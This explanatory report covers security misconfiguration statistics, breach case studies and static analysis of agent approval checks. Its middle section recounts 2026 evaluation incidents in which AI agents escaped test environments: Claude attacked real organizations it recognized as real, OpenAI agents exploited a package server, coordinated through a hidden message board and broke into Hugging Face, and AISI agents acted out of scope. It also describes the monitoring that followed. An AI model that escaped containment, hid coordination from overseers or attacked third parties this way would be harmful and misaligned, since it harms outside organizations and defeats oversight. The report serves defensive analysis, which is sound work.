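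OWASP reports that 3.00% of the tested applications had at least one of the 16 weaknesses in the misconfiguration category. Cryptographic failures were more common, at 3.80%, but rank only fourth. OWASP also scores how easily attackers can exploit each type of weakness and how much damage it can do, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean a high frequency.

myctrl.tools' *A02 Security Misconfiguration*, a copy of OWASP's text on the category, gives a much larger figure, reporting some form of misconfiguration in 100% of tested applications. The same sentence gives an average rate of 3.00% and about 719,000 occurrences. If OWASP counts each weakness at most once per application, those occurrences can involve at most 719,000 applications, or about 26% of the 2.8 million tested.

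The 100% is probably a wording error. According to *A05:2021*, a copy of the corresponding text from the previous edition, 90% of applications "were tested for" misconfiguration. The new figure is probably also the share of applications tested.

The 3.00% may be too low, however. Both copies give the rate as an average, apparently across the individual weaknesses. Because different applications can have different weaknesses, the share of applications with at least one could be well above 3%, though no more than about 26%.

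OWASP also added a category for mishandled exceptional conditions, in tenth place. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a standard dictionary of software flaws, lists the category's 24 weaknesses in *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*. They include failing open and missing a default case, as in a check that refuses only on the word "deny". But they also include dividing by zero and error messages that reveal secrets, so the category's rank is weak evidence of how often checks fail open.

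These results come from tests, and many of the applications may never have had a breach. They also mostly reflect what automated tools can find. A tool that checks for default passwords won't detect an approval step attached to the wrong function.

### How often a misconfiguration starts a breach

The telecommunications company Verizon collects records of security incidents from almost a hundred organizations, including insurers, police forces and firms that investigate break-ins. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers about 22,600 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party.

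Mistakes by insiders account for 1,750 of these breaches, or about 8%. The most common was sending data to the wrong recipient. Misconfiguration came second, ahead of losing a device or document. If each breach involved only one kind of mistake, misconfiguration caused fewer than half of the 1,750, or less than 4% of all breaches. On this evidence, misconfiguration is a regular cause of breaches but far from a leading one.

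Mistakes of all kinds accounted for 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition and 12% in the 2025 edition. Verizon has greatly expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion and espionage campaigns, which makes every other category a smaller share of the total, so the drop is not evidence that people have become more careful. Verizon writes that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before, which could be true of the number of breaches but not of the percentages on its cover.

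The figure of less than 4% could also be too low. Verizon uses "misconfiguration" to mean putting a data store on the internet without suitable access controls, so when an intruder gets in through a badly configured firewall, the record may show only hacking. Verizon adds that security researchers usually find the exposed data stores, and that nobody knows how often others found the same data first without reporting it.

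Verizon reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software vulnerability and 13% with stolen credentials. These shares exclude breaches caused by errors or by insiders' misuse, so a low rank for misconfiguration would not show that it rarely causes breaches. Verizon also classifies each breach by the intruder's first action rather than the weakness that allowed it. If a stolen password works because an administrator forgot to require a second login step, Verizon still counts the breach under stolen credentials.

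Misconfiguration's share of breaches also depends on how the term is defined. Some researchers count a missing security update as a misconfiguration, which would include many of the breaches in the 31% and make misconfiguration a leading cause. But we would learn little from that result about checks that are present and set wrongly.

### How often a misconfiguration makes a breach worse

Verizon doesn't estimate how many breaches spread further because of a bad setting. It does examine 157 techniques that intruders use to steal credentials or gain more privileges once they're inside. Tighter permissions would help against about 65% of the techniques, and better configuration against 33%. Software patches would help against only about 10%. (Some techniques have more than one remedy.)

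Verizon also reports that 97% of the devices assessed failed a check on how many wrong passwords a user can enter before being locked out. In 16% of the organizations whose permissions Verizon's partners mapped, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least about an 80% chance of reaching a key administrative account or system. In cloud systems run by outside suppliers, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and permission errors.

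This makes it very plausible that misconfigurations worsen breaches, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Measuring that would require comparing breaches at organizations with good settings and organizations with bad ones. The lockout figure would help little, because a mistake found on 97% of devices can't explain why some breaches spread and others don't.

### Rankings by opinion

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, ranks threats by asking professionals what worries them. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026) reports that misconfiguration and inadequate change control fell from first place in 2024 to fifth. According to Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026), the 507 respondents rated 23 issues from 1 to 10. Misconfiguration averaged 7.77, compared with 7.95 for the top issue, identity and access management,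 and 7.45 for the issue in eleventh place.

A gap of 0.18 points on a ten-point scale is a small drop. The categories also overlap. The identity and access category includes misconfigured trust relationships and excessive permissions, so some of the concern about misconfiguration may have moved there.

The research firm Gartner gave the highest figure, predicting in 2019 that 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 would be the customer's fault. An earlier Gartner forecast put the figure at 95%. Both are forecasts, though people often repeat them as if they were counts of actual failures. "The customer's fault" is also much broader than misconfiguration, since it could include an employee giving away a password.

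### Capital One, 2019

The American bank Capital One kept applications for its credit cards in storage rented from Amazon. A firewall stood between the internet and the bank's web applications, and the bank encrypted the stored data. According to the FBI's criminal complaint (2019), the breach went as follows:

1. A misconfiguration in the firewall let commands from outside reach a server in the bank's cloud system.
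2. Through that server, the intruder obtained credentials for an account that belonged to the firewall.
3. The account had permission to list the bank's storage folders and read files in them, although it didn't normally list folders in the course of its work.
4. On March 22, 2019, the intruder used the account to list the folders and copy data. There were more than 700 folders.

The encryption didn't protect the data, because the bank's systems decrypted it for an account with the right permissions. Capital One said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. For most of them, the data included names, addresses and incomes. The intruder also got about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 linked bank account numbers.

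Capital One did not notice the breach for almost four months. On July 17, a stranger emailed the bank's address for reporting security problems to say that some of its data seemed to be on the code-sharing site GitHub. The bank confirmed the breach two days later. Its own logs contained the commands from March, including the unusual request to list the folders. The FBI arrested a former Amazon employee, whom a jury convicted in 2022.

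Two settings were wrong. The firewall setting let the intruder into one server, and the account's permissions then let the intruder take 106 million people's data. If the account could have read only what a firewall needs, the same break-in would probably have been a minor incident. A survey that recorded only how the intruder got in would miss the permissions, which were the more damaging mistake.

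In 2020, Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined the bank $80 million. It faulted how the bank had assessed risks before moving to the cloud, and found that internal audits had missed many of the weaknesses there. Yet the bank had a firewall, encryption, logs and auditors, and all of them were working in some sense.

### Microsoft Power Apps, 2021

The second case involved data exposed through Power Apps, a Microsoft product that lets organizations build websites and forms with little programming. A builder could show a table of data as a list on a site and also publish it as a feed for other programs to read. To restrict who could read the feed, the builder had to define permissions for the table and then turn on a separate setting that applied them to the list. That setting was off by default, and while it was off, anyone could read the feed without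 logging in, even if the builder had defined the permissions correctly.

In *By Design* (2021), the security company UpGuard reported that on May 24, 2021, one of its analysts found a feed that exposed personal information. UpGuard looked for others and eventually found 47 organizations with exposed data, including American Airlines, Ford, the state of Indiana and Microsoft itself. The feeds contained 38 million records. Some were for Covid-19 contact tracing or vaccination appointments, and others included job applicants' Social Security numbers.

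UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on June 24. Microsoft closed the report five days later because the product was working as designed. UpGuard then contacted many of the organizations itself. Microsoft later released a tool for finding open lists and made new sites apply table permissions by default.

The length of exposure varied because the organizations had published their sites at different times. The 38 million figure is a count of records that anyone could have read, and nobody has shown that criminals copied them, so it isn't directly comparable to the number for Capital One.

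Microsoft's documentation had warned builders that the feeds were open unless they turned on the setting. Carelessness is a poor explanation when 47 organizations, including Microsoft itself, made the same mistake. The site looked finished and worked for every visitor whether the setting was on or off. With a fail-safe default, the builder would have seen an empty list and had a reason to check the setting.

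### Why people get settings wrong

Yin, Ma and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, examined 546 real misconfigurations. Of these, 309 came from customers of a commercial storage system, and 237 came from four open-source systems, including the database MySQL and the Apache web server. The results varied by system, so Yin and colleagues give them as ranges:

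| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Misconfigurations that were mistakes in a setting's value | 70.0–85.5% |
| Of those, values that broke a clear rule or format | 38.1–53.7% |
| Of those, values that conflicted with another setting | 12.2–29.7% |
| Misconfigurations that involved something outside the system itself | 21.7–57.3% |
| Misconfigurations where a message identified the mistake | 7.2–15.5% |

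Up to about half of the wrong values break a clear rule, so a program could reject them as soon as it reads the configuration file. The rest are harder to catch because they are valid but not what the person needed.

The sample is biased toward problems that somebody noticed, because the cases came largely from requests for help. A disabled security check that causes no trouble would rarely lead to such a request, so the true share of misconfigurations that the software itself identifies is probably even lower than 7.2–15.5%.

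In *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (2013), Xu, Zhang and colleagues put much of the responsibility on developers. Their tool, SPEX, analyzes a program's source code to work out what each setting requires, such as a number within a certain range. It then deliberately breaks those requirements to test how the program reacts. They tried it on one commercial storage system and six open-source server programs, with more than 2,500 settings in total.

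SPEX found 743 cases in which a program reacted badly to a wrong setting. Some programs crashed or hung. Others silently replaced or ignored the user's value, so the user would go on believing that the setting was in force. Developers had confirmed or fixed 364 of the cases by the time of publication, which is good evidence that these were real faults but doesn't show how often users run into them.

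Unlike the previous two studies, *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) asked the people who run the systems, first in interviews and then in a survey of 221 operators. The operators blamed a lack of knowledge and experience, time pressure, unclear responsibilities and too little checking of each other's work. Because these are volunteers' views of their own mistakes, they can't establish how much each cause contributes. The study also uses the broad definition of misconfiguration, which includes missing updates. Still, a company that only blames the last person who edited the file leaves most of these causes in place.

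### What carries over to agents

The same kinds of mistakes occur in agent code. The `mcp__payments` matcher that matches no tool is a valid value that doesn't do what its author wanted, so a program that checks only the format will accept it. Claude Code's old `--sandbox` flag is the kind of silently ignored setting that Xu and colleagues found in server programs. When a gateway drops a guardrail header, the mistake involves two systems, each of which may look correct on its own. Agents probably have more of these cross-system mistakes than a web server does, because their checks are spread across settings files, application code, gateways and the model provider.

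Restricting the permissions of the key on the shop's payments server would also limit the damage from undiscovered misconfigurations, as tighter permissions would have at Capital One.

These percentages can't be applied to agents' safety wrappers. OWASP's 3.00% describes web applications, and Verizon's 8% describes breaches at many kinds of organization, few of which are likely to have involved such wrappers. According to Campus Technology, the Cloud Security Alliance now includes MCP servers and agent permissions under misconfiguration, but its survey measures how concerned respondents are, not how often misconfiguration occurs. Verizon's method would also miss many wrapper failures because they aren't breaches. If the refunds agent pays out $250 without approval, the shop loses money, but no data reach an unauthorized person.

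A misconfigured agent can also do harm sooner than an open data feed, which is harmless until somebody reads it and may never be read. The agent keeps acting, so a disconnected approval step can cost the shop money on the first ordinary working day.

The biggest difference may be who notices the fault. Outsiders discovered both the Capital One and the Power Apps problems, and Verizon says outside researchers are usually the ones who discover exposed data stores. They can find them because the data are on the public internet. Nobody outside the shop can see that its approval step doesn't run, so the shop's developers have to look for the fault themselves.

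## Test environments at AI labs that were not closed in 2026

Before releasing a model, AI companies and some government bodies test how well it can hack. An agent typically has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The testers want to measure the model's full ability, so they switch off the classifiers that normally block such work. The test environment is then the main barrier between the agent and real systems.

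In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents being tested had acted against real organizations or people. Of these cases, only Anthropic's began with an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake.

### An open connection at Anthropic's evaluation partner

Anthropic ran some of its hacking tests in an environment belonging to an outside firm, Irregular. The prompt told Claude that everything in the environment was simulated and that it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew it.

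In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations, and four of those runs affected the same one. Irregular had chosen a fictional target whose name matched a real company's web domain. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, code that Claude put online ran on 15 systems belonging to outsiders. In the sixth run, Claude stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

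The fault triggered no alarm and went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, from the earliest incidents in April until Anthropic found the first signs of them on July 23. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days before, and then found all three incidents among 141,006 runs in two days. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

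Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a random 10% would have had about a 47% chance. Other runs may have reached the internet without harming anyone, which would raise the chance of a sample revealing the fault. Trying to open a public web page from one of the test machines would have exposed the fault without relying on chance.

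Telling Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access didn't block access, and it probably made things worse, because Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. One model, Mythos 5, recognized early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. That is a sensible change, because an instruction still applies when a misconfigured network would make such a claim false.

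A month later, Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to block all outside connections by default except the one to the model. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds any, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

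Anthropic also searched recent internal evaluations for faults like the one in Irregular's environment. It found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

### A package server at OpenAI

OpenAI's tests had a narrower opening, which OpenAI knew about. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server could download packages from the internet, but the agents had no direct internet connection. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described this setup as a "highly isolated environment".

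The agents got out of the test environment through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for something that would help them pass a hacking test called ExploitGym.

OpenAI had also meant to keep most agents separate from one another, but that boundary was much weaker. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, many agents used the same credentials for the package server, which let them leave files for each other without exploiting any flaw. In May they began using the server as a message board.

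OpenAI later withdrew the shared credentials and rebuilt the server, but agents soon found another way to leave messages there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board in July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. They note that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so any agents sharing a server could notice each other.

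Agents first reached the internet through the package server on May 26. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, agents got out again through the rebuilt one on July 8, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19. The route was therefore available for about 40 days and then for another 11. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had several warnings during that time:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
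| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run needn't stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the package server's collapse under agent activity, and staff found an unauthorized account | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
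| July 19 | A security tool reported unusual activity involving the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

By June 27, staff knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they did not treat this as urgent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not yet understood what this meant for containment, and says the company is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

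The break-in at Hugging Face ended six days before the last alert. Hugging Face had detected it independently and announced it on July 16. Willison notes that the company didn't yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It is also adding two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work and barring that work from reaching the internet through other services. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule applies the fail-closed principle to staff decisions, and it would probably have stopped the June 27 run.

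OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so the incident is an easy test of the system. The alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on June 27.

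### Misconfiguration or escape

The technology site BTW Media described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as "the same configuration failure". Anthropic disagrees, saying OpenAI's models exploited a new vulnerability while Claude used a path that was already open. Both companies have reasons to prefer Anthropic's account, since it makes Claude look less determined to escape and lets OpenAI point to flaws in another company's product.

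OpenAI's technical report nonetheless supports the distinction for internet access. The block on direct connections worked. On July 9 it stopped an agent from connecting out, and the agent then had to exploit the package server. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws, so the evidence for them doesn't come from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI's configuration still mattered. It blocked direct connections but left a second route through the package server, which was safe only if the server had no exploitable flaws. The block didn't cover this route, which makes it much like the shop's fallback client. But OpenAI had knowingly accepted the route because agents needed packages, so calling it a misconfiguration would stretch the term. The term better fits the boundary between agents, because OpenAI believed its agents were isolated but had itself issued the credentials that let them communicate.

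It is unclear how much a tighter configuration would have helped. Separate credentials might have prevented the first message board, and without that board, fewer agents would have learned how to get out. But the agents found new flaws after OpenAI removed the shared credentials. Wijk and colleagues can't settle the question because their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned fixes, and they didn't set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

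Anthropic's account also leaves out what the misunderstanding with Irregular was and which company was responsible for closing the connection. Its explanation of the cause has changed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior fits its developers' intentions. By the end of August, it blamed both operational security and two alignment problems (self-serving reasoning and recklessness).

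The later version is more convincing. The open connection explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why one model, Opus 4.7, identified the target as real in all four of its runs and attacked it anyway.

### A connection left open on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access to let them download tools and to see what they could do under realistic conditions. AISI ran 122 tests with seven models. In 10 of the tests, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

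AISI had chosen the setting, so this wasn't a silent misconfiguration. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A review comparing the settings with AISI's intentions would have found no mismatch.

In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks this may have encouraged agents to go out of scope, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also did so in some runs with correct instructions.

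AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, as AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, finer network controls, and checks that each task can be solved within its scope.

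### What a routine check would have found

A must-deny test on the network, such as trying to load an outside page from the test machine, would have exposed Anthropic's fault in seconds. At OpenAI, the same test would have passed because direct connections were blocked. A test through the package server could also have been misleading. On July 6, just after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later.

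A different simple test might have helped OpenAI in May, in which one test agent left a file on the package server and a second tried to read it. The second agent would probably have succeeded, showing OpenAI that its agents weren't isolated. Finding the unknown flaws would have required someone to seriously attack the server. OpenAI is building tools to run such attacks regularly with its own models, and Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins.

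### When the setup changes the score

A misconfigured test can also give a wrong result even if nothing escapes the test environment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error had given GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start.

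GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If the runs were independent, that would normally support a success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. But the figure applies only to a model that starts with the extra access, and more runs with the same error wouldn't show how often the model succeeds without that access. To measure that, AISI would have to correct the setup and repeat the test.

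The result still shows a large advance. AISI hadn't planted a way into the network, so the models had to find their own, and their extra access alone wouldn't have provided one. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the comparison between the models is also valid.

Errors in a test environment are hard to notice because people can mistake an agent's extra access for skill, or a broken task for a difficult one. In OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so tasks that may have been broken were pushing agents toward the boundary of the test environment as well as lowering their scores.

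### Why the cases don't give a rate

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. They also don't establish how often test environments are left open. Claude broke into a real organization in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That count excludes runs in which the environment had an open connection but the agent solved its task without looking outside. Disclosures also depend on which labs search for incidents, and Anthropic might not have found its own by now if OpenAI hadn't published first.

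The closest figure to a misconfiguration rate comes from training environments. In April, before any of these disclosures, Anthropic froze changes to the environments it uses to train models and reviewed those environments. It flagged more than 10% of them, but the problems included broken tasks and opportunities to cheat as well as misconfiguration, and Anthropic doesn't say how many environments had each problem.

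Around the same time, Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The affected runs involved no break-ins, so a count of security incidents would not include them.

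## Static analysis: finding missing checks before the code runs

Static analysis means examining a program's code and settings without running it. It suits silent misconfiguration because the mistake is usually in the files before the agent does any harm. An analyzer can also check rarely used branches as easily as common ones, whereas a developer testing the refund shop by hand will mostly try what customers usually do.

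### Checking every path to the payment

An analyzer can represent a program as a control-flow graph, in which each node is a step and each arrow leads to a step that may come next. Node A dominates node B if every path from the program's entry to B passes through A. The shop's approval step must dominate its payment step.

Let Dom(*n*) be the set of nodes that dominate node *n*. The entry has only itself as a dominator. For every other node,

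Dom(*n*) = {*n*} ∪ (the nodes that appear in Dom(*p*) for every predecessor *p* of *n*),

where a predecessor is a node with an arrow leading to *n*. The formula works because a step lies on every path to *n* only if it is *n* itself or lies on every path to each of *n*'s predecessors. The standard algorithm has three steps:

1. Set Dom(entry) to {entry}, and give every other node the full set of nodes.
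2. Recalculate each of those other sets with the formula.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass changes nothing.

The sets can only shrink, so the algorithm always stops.

Suppose the shop's developer adds a branch that retries refunds interrupted by an outage. The developer assumes that staff had already approved them, so the branch goes straight to payment. The program now has five steps:

```
Start    ->  Approve, Retry
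Approve  ->  Pay (if approved), Record (if refused)
Retry    ->  Pay
Pay      ->  Record
```

| Node | Predecessors | Dominators at the start | Dominators after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Start | Start |
| Approve | Start | All five nodes | Start, Approve |
| Retry | Start | All five nodes | Start, Retry |
| Pay | Approve, Retry | All five nodes | Start, Pay |
| Record | Approve, Pay | All five nodes | Start, Record |

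A second pass changes nothing. Approve isn't among Pay's dominators, so the program can pay a refund without approval. This would happen to any refund still waiting for approval when the outage began. If the developer sends Retry to Approve instead, Pay's dominators become Start, Approve and Pay.

Dominance shows that the approval step ran, but not that the program acted on the answer. If a refusal also led to Pay, Approve would still dominate Pay. An analyzer can catch this error by making "approved" a separate node and requiring that node to dominate Pay. The analyzer also has to track the amount through the program to establish that it didn't change after approval.

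The dominance test can also raise a false alarm. If the retry branch had its own approval step, neither approval would dominate Pay, even though every path would contain one. An analyzer can instead delete all the approval nodes and search for a remaining path from Start to Pay. In the faulty program, it would find Start → Retry → Pay, which shows the developer where the mistake is.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can run this search on agent workflows. The tool builds the graph from programs written with LangGraph, CrewAI and two other frameworks, and it checks a graph of 5,000 nodes in about a tenth of a second. However, the path search is optional. The basic check only looks for a human approval step somewhere in the graph, so the shop's faulty program would pass.

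Agentproof identifies approval steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in their names. It would therefore misclassify a step called `manager_signoff` as a model call, and it might count `human_readable_summary` as an approval. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for pauses instead.

The researchers tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, and it reported that 10 had no approval step. They report 75% precision with one false alarm, which implies that three of the 10 workflows contained clear mistakes and six were debatable. An analyzer can establish that an approval step is missing, but a person still has to decide whether the task needs one.

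### Turning the mistakes into rules

Semgrep is an analyzer that searches source code for patterns written much like the code itself. CodeQL loads a program's structure into a database, so a developer can search for relationships between distant parts. A settings validator compares a settings file with a list of permitted names and values. Together, these tools can check for many of the mistakes in the earlier sections:

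| Mistake | Rule | What to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| The logger receives text before the redactor | Only a function that redacts its input may write to the log | Source code |
| A matcher matches no tool | Every matcher must match at least one known tool | Settings and tool list |
| A payment tool has no hook | Every tool that can send money must match a hook | Settings and tool list |
| A helper pays refunds directly | Only the payment service may call the provider | Source code |
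| A setting's name is misspelled | Unknown names are errors | Settings |
| A guardrail runs beside the agent | Every input guardrail must set blocking mode explicitly | Source code |
| A broken hook lets calls through | Every protective hook must set `onFailure` to `"block"` | Settings |

A rule about the order of the two wrappers would be simpler, but neither order protects both requests and results.

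The rule for matchers has to copy the harness's matching logic. A validator that treated `mcp__payments` as a regular expression would find it in the names of all the payments tools and approve it, although Claude Code would match it to none of them. The rule for payment tools covers patterns that match some of those tools but miss others, such as `reverse_charge`. It requires someone to keep a list of the tools that can send money.

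In Semgrep, the rule against direct payments could look like this:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: refund-outside-payment-service
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Only payment_service.py may send refunds
    pattern: provider.refund(...)
    paths:
      exclude:
        - payment_service.py
```

This rule would find the helper in `close_complaint` and the recall job if both call `provider.refund`. It would miss the fallback client, which sends its requests to the payments server, so the shop needs a second rule for connections that don't go through the gateway.

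Developers can run these rules on every code change. This makes it easier to be strict about unknown settings, because rejecting one during code review delays only that change, while rejecting it at startup can stop everyone's work. The validator needs the list of settings for the version the company runs, or it will reject new settings and accept ones that no longer work.

A rule also needs a precise requirement. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify. In three benchmarks that did, ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on a tool's arguments. One of their examples is requiring approval for refunds above $50. A check like this is probably also the easiest kind for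 an analyzer to look for, because it can be a single named function that runs before the refund.

Researchers have looked for missing checks in operating systems for decades. In 2001, Dawson Engler and colleagues at Stanford inferred rules from the code itself. If most of a program's calls to a function followed a certain check, their tool reported the exceptions. In 2002, Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger of IBM searched the Linux kernel for sensitive operations on objects that no security hook had authorized. Their method needed a list of those operations. Engler's method needed most of the code to be right already, so it would fail in the refund shop, where only one of the five routes to a refund goes through the approval step.

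*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Its checker, MalvaGuard, pairs each kind of tool use with the guard it should have, then searches the surrounding function for that guard. One missing guard can produce several warnings, so there can be more warnings than mistakes.

### What a developer can't learn from the files

A harness often runs tools with a line such as `tools[name](**args)`, where the name comes from the model's output. An ordinary analyzer can't tell which function will run, so it may lose track of the execution path where the agent acts. The checker in *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) finds direct calls to functions on a list of effects, but misses calls chosen at run time or made inside third-party packages.

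*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this by analyzing the framework's declarations. If a developer gives an agent a list of tools, AgentFlow adds an arrow from the agent to each tool. It also adds arrows for handoffs and puts guardrails and approval rules on the arrows they protect. For the shop, it should draw an arrow to `issue_refund` that passes through the approval step, and an unguarded arrow to any other payment tool declared in the code. It includes every route the program permits because nobody can predict which one the model will take.

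Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent programs and reported 238 cases in which untrusted text could influence a powerful tool. Of 100 sampled reports, 73 were correct. AgentFlow can miss tools that a program adds while running and guards that developers wrap in their own functions. It also doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code.

Tools from MCP servers leave a bigger gap in static analysis because the server supplies the list of tools when the agent connects. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) describes one coding session in which a list made at the start missed 100 tools that the agent loaded later. The agent's shell and other existing tools could already produce every kind of effect the new tools could, but a validator that checks matchers against the original list would still lack the 100 names.

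*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner of the same name. The scanner has a separate command that connects to a running MCP server and lists its tools without using any of them. It can also report changes from an earlier list. This comparison could alert the shop's developer to a new payment tool before the agent used it.

Settings create similar uncertainty, because the harness combines the project's files with personal settings and remote policy only at startup. An analyzer might therefore approve a hook that a personal setting disables, or report a rule as missing when the remote policy supplies it.

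Liu (2026), in *$\lambda_A$*, measured how often a tool raises false alarms when it reads only part of an agent's setup. Liu's tool looks for structural mistakes, such as a loop with no way to finish, and it reported problems in 94.1% of 835 real configurations. When it read only the settings files, about 54% of its reports were correct. When it also read the accompanying Python code, precision rose to 96–100% in two samples, because many of the parts that seemed missing were in the code. A tool that looks for missing safety checks would raise the same kind of false alarm if it read only a settings file that lists an agent's tools, while the developer had set the approval rules in Python.

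The shop could reduce the uncertainty by exporting the combined settings and tool list each time the agent starts, then applying the same rules to them. This check would still miss tools loaded after startup. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that, in general, a scan can reveal a missing approval hook but can't guarantee that an existing one will work when the agent runs.

### guardscope's checklist for controls

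The static stage of guardscope examines the code of the control, such as a gateway, whereas most analyzers examine the agent's code. It predicts which of the 15 action paths the control can check. It first records where the control can run, whether the control can block actions or only observe them, which kinds of action it can interpret, and what it writes to its log.

The analysis then follows a fixed checklist for each path. It sets out what the control would have to intercept and what code would count as evidence that it does so. The verdict is one of four:

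- *checkable*: the control can check the path;
- *not-checkable*: the control can't check it;
- *conditional*: the answer depends on how someone deploys the control;
- *uncertain*: the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Every verdict must cite supporting files. Toyoda and colleagues then compare the verdicts with those expected from the control's position in the system. The "uncertain" verdict is an advantage because many scanners report nothing both when the code is sound and when they can't analyze it.

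The evidence for the verdicts is weaker than it appears from the checklist. Toyoda and colleagues classified most of the systems in their survey from documentation alone. AI models did much of the source analysis and people checked the results, but the paper doesn't report how often the static verdicts were right. For a company choosing a gateway, the checklist is probably most useful as a list of questions for the vendor.

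### How often the analyzers are right

Recall is the share of real faults that an analyzer finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Low recall means misses, and low precision means false alarms. The best figures for agent code vary enormously:

| Analyzer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 95% of 42 known faults | 87% on the same test |
| Semgrep with general rules | 24% of the same 42 faults | 100% on the same test |
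| ClawAudit rules added to Semgrep | 67% of 217 published faults | 12% of 25 reports on current code |
| ClawAudit queries added to CodeQL | 75% of the same 217 faults | 12% of 25 reports on current code |

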